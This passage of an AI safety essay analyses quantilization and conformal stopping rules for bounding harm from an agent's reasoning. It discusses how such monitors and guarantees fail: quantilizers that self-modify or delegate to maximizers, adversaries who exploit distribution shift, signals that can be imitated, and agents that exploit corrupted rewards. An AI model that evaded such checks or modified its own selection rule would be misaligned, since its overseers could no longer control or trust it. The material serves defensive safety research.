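An agent that stays close to trusted reasoning rarely runs a computation that is rare in trusted reasoning, even if it would be very useful. Suppose a computation would gain 1,000, but trusted reasoning runs it once in a million times. With *q* = 0.1, the agent runs it at most once in 100,000 times, which adds at most 0.01 to its expected gain. For the agent to run it half the time, *q* would have to be 0.000002. The limit on expected harm would then be 25, which rules nothing out because the harm is a probability and can't exceed 1. If trusted reasoning never runs a computation, the agent never will either.

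Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer a reason to accept some of this loss. They study agents that pursue a fixed, outcome-based objective that only approximates what the designers want. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe, as when an untrained robot falls over, but great competence leads to catastrophe. For example, a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world. Limiting capability by the right amount averts catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. Quantilization is one way to limit how strongly an agent selects, and *q* sets how strict the limit is.

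Their argument applies less well to thoughts. A simulation of someone in pain may do harm even if it has no competence at pursuing a goal, so random computation is not obviously safe. It is also hard to find the right amount of optimization. *Embedded Agency* warns that optimizing harder seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until a possibly sudden failure. In the example, the expected gain rises steadily as *q* falls, but the guaranteed net value turns negative below about 0.048, and the gains alone would not reveal this.

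*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives another version of the rule and shows that the order of events matters too. Some states of the agent's environment report a false reward, and an agent that maximised reward might settle in one of them. The paper's agent instead picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If 1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.9 on a scale up to 1. The agent's average shortfall is small when corrupt states are rare. But before it applies the rule, the agent wanders until it has visited every state at least once. That is harmless when the only danger is a misleading reward, but an agent that had to try every computation once would run all the dangerous ones before the rule began to protect it.

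The guarantee also limits harm without ensuring hidden benefits. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose 1% of ordinary thoughts have side effects that lose 1,000 units of value, another 1% have side effects that gain 1,000, and the agent's value estimates miss both. These effects cancel out on average, but the harms alone average 10 per thought. With *q* = 0.1, the expected harm could rise to 100, and nothing ensures that the benefits rise with it. Trusted reasoning therefore has to cause little harm, even when its benefits outweigh that harm.

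A small probability may not be enough when the computation is a decision to replace the agent's own selection rule or to hand its decisions to a system that maximises. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid such delegation if the trusted distribution made it unusual. *Embedded Agency* replies, in effect, that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it modifies itself or builds new agents. At *q* = 0.1, a quantilizer makes such a change at most ten times as often as trusted reasoning would, but a single change would end the guarantee for every later thought.

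## Stopping rules calibrated on past reasoning

Quantilization relies on evidence that trusted reasoning is safe on average. Distribution-free risk control, a group of statistical methods, uses such evidence to set a stopping rule. Designers collect records of earlier reasoning, calculate how often each possible stopping threshold would have led to an error, and choose one that keeps the error rate below a target. They don't need hazard estimates, and the guarantee holds whatever distribution the records come from. But new cases must resemble the old ones, and there must be enough records to reveal the errors. Both conditions are hard to meet for rare and irreversible harms.

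### Conformal risk control

The simplest of these methods limits the average loss on the next case. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, set it out for any model that has an adjustable threshold λ:

1. Choose a loss between 0 and some maximum *B*, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.
2. Order the thresholds so that a higher λ is more cautious and never increases the loss in any case.
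3. Collect *n* calibration cases with known outcomes, and calculate the average loss R(λ) that each threshold would have produced.
4. Use the lowest λ that satisfies the condition below, or the most cautious λ if none does.

*n*/(*n* + 1) × R(λ) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The second term on the left counts the unseen new case at the maximum possible loss. The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 cases, so its expected loss is the average loss over all of them, which the condition keeps at or below α.

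Suppose there are 199 calibration cases and the target is a 5% rate of wrong answers. With *k* wrong answers, the condition becomes (*k* + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05, so the designers can use the threshold that stops reasoning earliest among those that would have produced at most nine wrong answers.

The method uses nearly all of the permitted risk. In a test on medical images with 1,000 calibration cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed a model to miss 10% of the relevant pixels on average, and it missed 9.87%. However, the guarantee can fail if a more cautious threshold sometimes increases the loss, and the expected loss can then be close to the maximum.

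### Learn then Test

Because conformal risk control limits an average over possible calibration sets, an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose risk is well above the target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a guarantee about the threshold that the designers actually use. For each candidate threshold, they test the hypothesis that its risk is above α. If the loss is always 0 or 1 and a threshold would have caused *k* errors in *n* cases, the p-value is

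P(Binomial(*n*, α) ≤ *k*)

This is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true risk were exactly α. The designers test the thresholds from the most cautious to the boldest, certify each one with a p-value of at most δ, and stop at the first failure. They must fix this order before looking at the calibration data. If the calibration cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution, then

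P(every certified threshold has a risk of at most α) ≥ 1 − δ

The designers can therefore choose the certified threshold that uses the least computation. The loss no longer has to fall as the threshold becomes more cautious, though more thresholds pass the test when the loss mostly falls.

The stronger guarantee of Learn then Test requires fewer wrong answers in the record. With 199 cases and both the target and δ set to 5%, it allows at most four, compared with nine under conformal risk control. Four wrong answers give a p-value of 0.027, which is below δ, while five give 0.064.

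### Calibrated stopping in language models

Several recent papers use these methods to decide when a language model should stop its chain of thought. An example from *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* shows why stopping early can work. A model had to calculate a person's age, which was 109. When the researchers interrupted it at intervals, it answered 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. It had the right answer after 512 tokens but kept reasoning until 1,060.

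The paper uses Learn then Test to limit the share of questions that the model would have answered correctly with full reasoning but gets wrong by stopping early. On four open models and five benchmarks, it compares a fixed token budget with a learned rule that monitors the model's provisional answers. With a target of 5%, the mean realised risk was at most 3.6%. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B, one of the four models.

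| Task | Tokens saved, fixed budget | Tokens saved, learned rule | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 33.6% | 50.6% | 96.8% | 93.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 18.3% | 28.7% | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 33.4% | 19.2% | 82.3% | 79.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 4.7% | 19.2% | 63.0% | 62.3% |

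The fixed budget does well on MMLU-Pro partly because the model gets many of the questions wrong even with full reasoning, so stopping early on those questions doesn't lower its accuracy.

In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead trained small classifiers to read the internal activations of three models with 32 to 70 billion parameters. One classifier predicts whether the model's current answer matches the one it would eventually give, so it can be trained and calibrated without knowing the correct answers. On 50 held-out questions from the dataset used for calibration, the method cut thinking tokens by up to 60% with little loss of accuracy. On three other benchmarks, it saved at most 20%. With error limits set from 5% to 50%, the classifier that predicted agreement generally stayed within the limit on those three benchmarks, but one that predicted correctness was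 overconfident.

*Conformal Thinking* adds a second threshold, which makes the model give up on a question if its confidence isn't rising fast enough. The paper sets both thresholds with upper confidence bounds on the risk. In tests with 50 calibration questions from a mathematics competition, thresholds chosen without a correction for the small sample often exceeded the target risk, while corrected thresholds kept the risk below it.

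The calibrated decision can also come after the reasoning. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) makes a model finish within a token limit, then uses conformal risk control to decide whether to submit its answer. The target was wrong submissions on at most 6.5% of problems. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the rate was 5.8% on one mathematics benchmark, down from 30.3% without the filter, and 7.1% on another. The 7.1% is consistent with the guarantee, which limits only the average over many calibration and test sets. Generation was 2.23 times as fast as with the untrained model, which had twice the token limit and was not forced to finish.

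### When more thinking is the danger

The risk in all these papers is a wrong or withheld answer, not a catastrophe, so researchers can cause thousands of such errors on benchmark questions, count them and try again. Thinking longer is also the cautious choice in most of these methods. If no early stop passes the test in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, the model finishes its reasoning, and by definition loses no question to early stopping.

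The same mathematics can be used when stopping sooner is the cautious choice. Let the loss be 1 if a serious harm has occurred by the time the agent stops, and let a higher threshold λ make it stop sooner. Raising λ can then never increase the loss, as conformal risk control requires. This assumes that stopping is safe. If stopping could also cause the harm, as with the patient who is struggling to breathe, only Learn then Test would still apply, and it might not certify any threshold.

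A calibrated rule would count the harms that C had actually caused, even if a mistaken safety argument had put C's estimated hazard at zero. This is one clear advantage over a hazard budget, which relies on that estimate.

But like a budget for expected hazard, the rule limits only an average, so it would still allow harm to be certain in one case out of 2,000.

### How many harmless runs a rare hazard requires

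Showing that a hazard is low takes a very long record. If none of the *n* calibration cases was harmful, conformal risk control requires 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α, and Learn then Test with 95% confidence requires (1 − α)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

| Limit on hazard | Harmless cases, conformal risk control | Harmless cases, Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 |
| 0.0005 | 1,999 | 5,990 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 29,956 |

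If the record contains one harm, the numbers of cases needed for a limit of 0.0005 rise to 3,999 and about 9,500. With fewer than 1,999 cases, conformal risk control would make the agent in the three-computation example stop at once and gain nothing. Chen and Li's rule likewise submits no answers when it has too few calibration cases for its target.

Even 1,999 harmless cases are weaker evidence than they seem. If A's hazard is 0.001, twice the budget, it still has a 13.5% chance of getting through that many runs without harm, and the designers would then certify it. The guarantee still holds because it averages over all possible records, including the other 86.5%, in which A causes harm and fails the test. But that average is of little help to designers whose record happens to be harmless despite A's hazard. With 5,990 runs, A's chance of passing falls to about 0.25%.

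Safe computations can also fail the test. B's estimated hazard is a fifth of the budget, yet B has only about a 55% chance of completing 5,990 runs without harm. With 20,000 runs, the test would allow up to four harms and B would pass about 95% of the time, but those runs would cause two serious harms on average. Testing a computation thousands of times can therefore do much more harm than the budget allows for using it.

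If dangerous thoughts gave warning signs, designers could try to calibrate on those instead. Suppose that a reversible warning always comes before serious harm, and that at most one warning in 100 leads to it. Limiting warnings to 5% of cases would then limit the hazard to 0.0005, and testing that 5% limit would take only 59 runs without a warning. But testing the one-in-100 figure in the same way would take 299 warnings that the designers allowed to run their course, with none leading to serious harm.

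### Harms that leave no record

Even an unlimited number of runs would not help when a harm erases its own record. Suppose that 1,000 agents each try to run a computation 1,999 times, that each run has a hazard of 0.001, and that the harm destroys both the agent and its log. About 135 logs would survive, and every one would show 1,999 harmless runs. Applying conformal risk control to any of these logs would certify the computation as within a budget of 0.0005, although its hazard is twice that.

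The calculation goes wrong because the harmful cases are missing from the data. A surviving log would look the same whether the hazard was 0.001 or 0.1, although fewer logs would survive at 0.1. The early safety argument for the particle collider had a similar gap because it relied on the Earth's survival.

Someone who knew how many agents had started could count the missing logs. Designers could make this possible by running isolated copies of an agent and keeping the records elsewhere. That would work for a computation that destroys or corrupts only the copy that runs it, but not for a harm that could kill everyone who might read the records, because no surviving reader could ever find such a harm in them. With simulated suffering, the log survives, but nobody can tell which cases to mark as harmful.

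### Adversaries and other shifts

An adversary can choose the new case after studying the rule. Coral's enemy could keep the dangerous statement out of every calibration case and make it relevant only after the agent was deployed. The old and new cases would then not be exchangeable, so 5,990 harmless runs would be no evidence about the next one.

Stopping rules can also miss their risk target after an ordinary change of benchmark. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, rules calibrated on one benchmark and used on another exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 pairs, and recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the risk back below the target every time. In *Conformal Thinking*, corrected thresholds still met the target when transferred between mathematics and science questions, but the rule for giving up worked less well when the calibration problems needed much less reasoning than the test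 problems. Recalibration is a good remedy when errors do little harm, but for a hazard of 0.0005 it would require another 5,990 harmless runs after every change.

An agent can also cause the shift itself, because a new way of choosing computations leads to cases that were rare under the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) addresses this by using data from a safe policy to set a parameter on a new policy, with a guarantee about the new policy's risk. As with quantilization, the evidence comes from behaviour that the designers already trust.

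*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to data that break the original assumption. A useful guarantee of this kind has to limit the shift in some way. If the probability of every set of cases changes by at most ε, then

new hazard ≤ old hazard + ε

An ε of 0.001 could therefore triple a hazard of 0.0005. If no kind of case becomes more than ten times as common, the hazard rises at most tenfold, so the designers would need about 60,000 harmless runs, as they would for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. The designers cannot establish either limit from the old records, and an adversary who introduces a new kind of case exceeds the second limit however high they set it.

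A different extension, *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), controls conditional value at risk instead of the average loss. It still requires exchangeable cases and a loss that never increases as the stopping rule becomes more cautious.

### Monitoring without calibration data

Another approach does without calibration cases and looks for evidence within the current line of thought. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at each step that some signal, such as the stability of the model's answer, is above its recent trend. The gambler's wealth after *t* steps is

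E_t = (1 + λ₁φ₁) × (1 + λ₂φ₂) × … × (1 + λ_tφ_t)

Here φ is the evidence from a step, between −1 and 1, and λ is the share of wealth bet on it. The gambler must choose λ before seeing φ. If the signal has no systematic tendency to rise, the bets don't make money on average, so the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often anyone checks. When the wealth reaches 1/α, the model stops and gives its current answer. A second gambler bets that the signal is falling, and the model gives up if that gambler wins.

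Lee and colleagues tested this with three models on four mathematics benchmarks. Using at most half the tokens of full reasoning, their method averaged 57.4% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for the best version of Conformal Thinking and 72.6% for full reasoning. When neither their method nor Conformal Thinking could give up on a question, they averaged 56.7% and 54.5%.

The guarantee covers only false alarms in the signal. As the paper acknowledges, it does not limit the probability that an early answer is wrong. If a similar monitor were used to detect dangerous thoughts, the guarantee would limit how often the monitor interrupted lines of thought with no unusual drift, but not how often it missed dangerous ones.

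Designers could reverse the bet by presuming that a line of thought is dangerous and letting it continue freely only after the gambler wins. To limit the probability of a mistaken clearance to 0.0005, the gambler's wealth would have to reach 2,000. Lee and colleagues cap each bet at half the gambler's wealth, so it can grow by at most 50% per step and would need at least 19 steps to get there. The agent would have to run the suspect reasoning during all 19. The designers would also have to know how the signal behaves during dangerous reasoning, and an adversary could imitate a safe signal.

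An agent can use the same mathematics to monitor a series of completed runs. Suppose the wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.0005) after each harmless run and falls to zero after a harm. If every run has a hazard of at least 0.0005, whatever happened before it, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This bound holds even if the agent checks after every run and the runs are dependent or differ in hazard. But reaching 20 takes 5,990 harmless runs, and it is evidence only against the claim that every run had a hazard of at least 0.0005.
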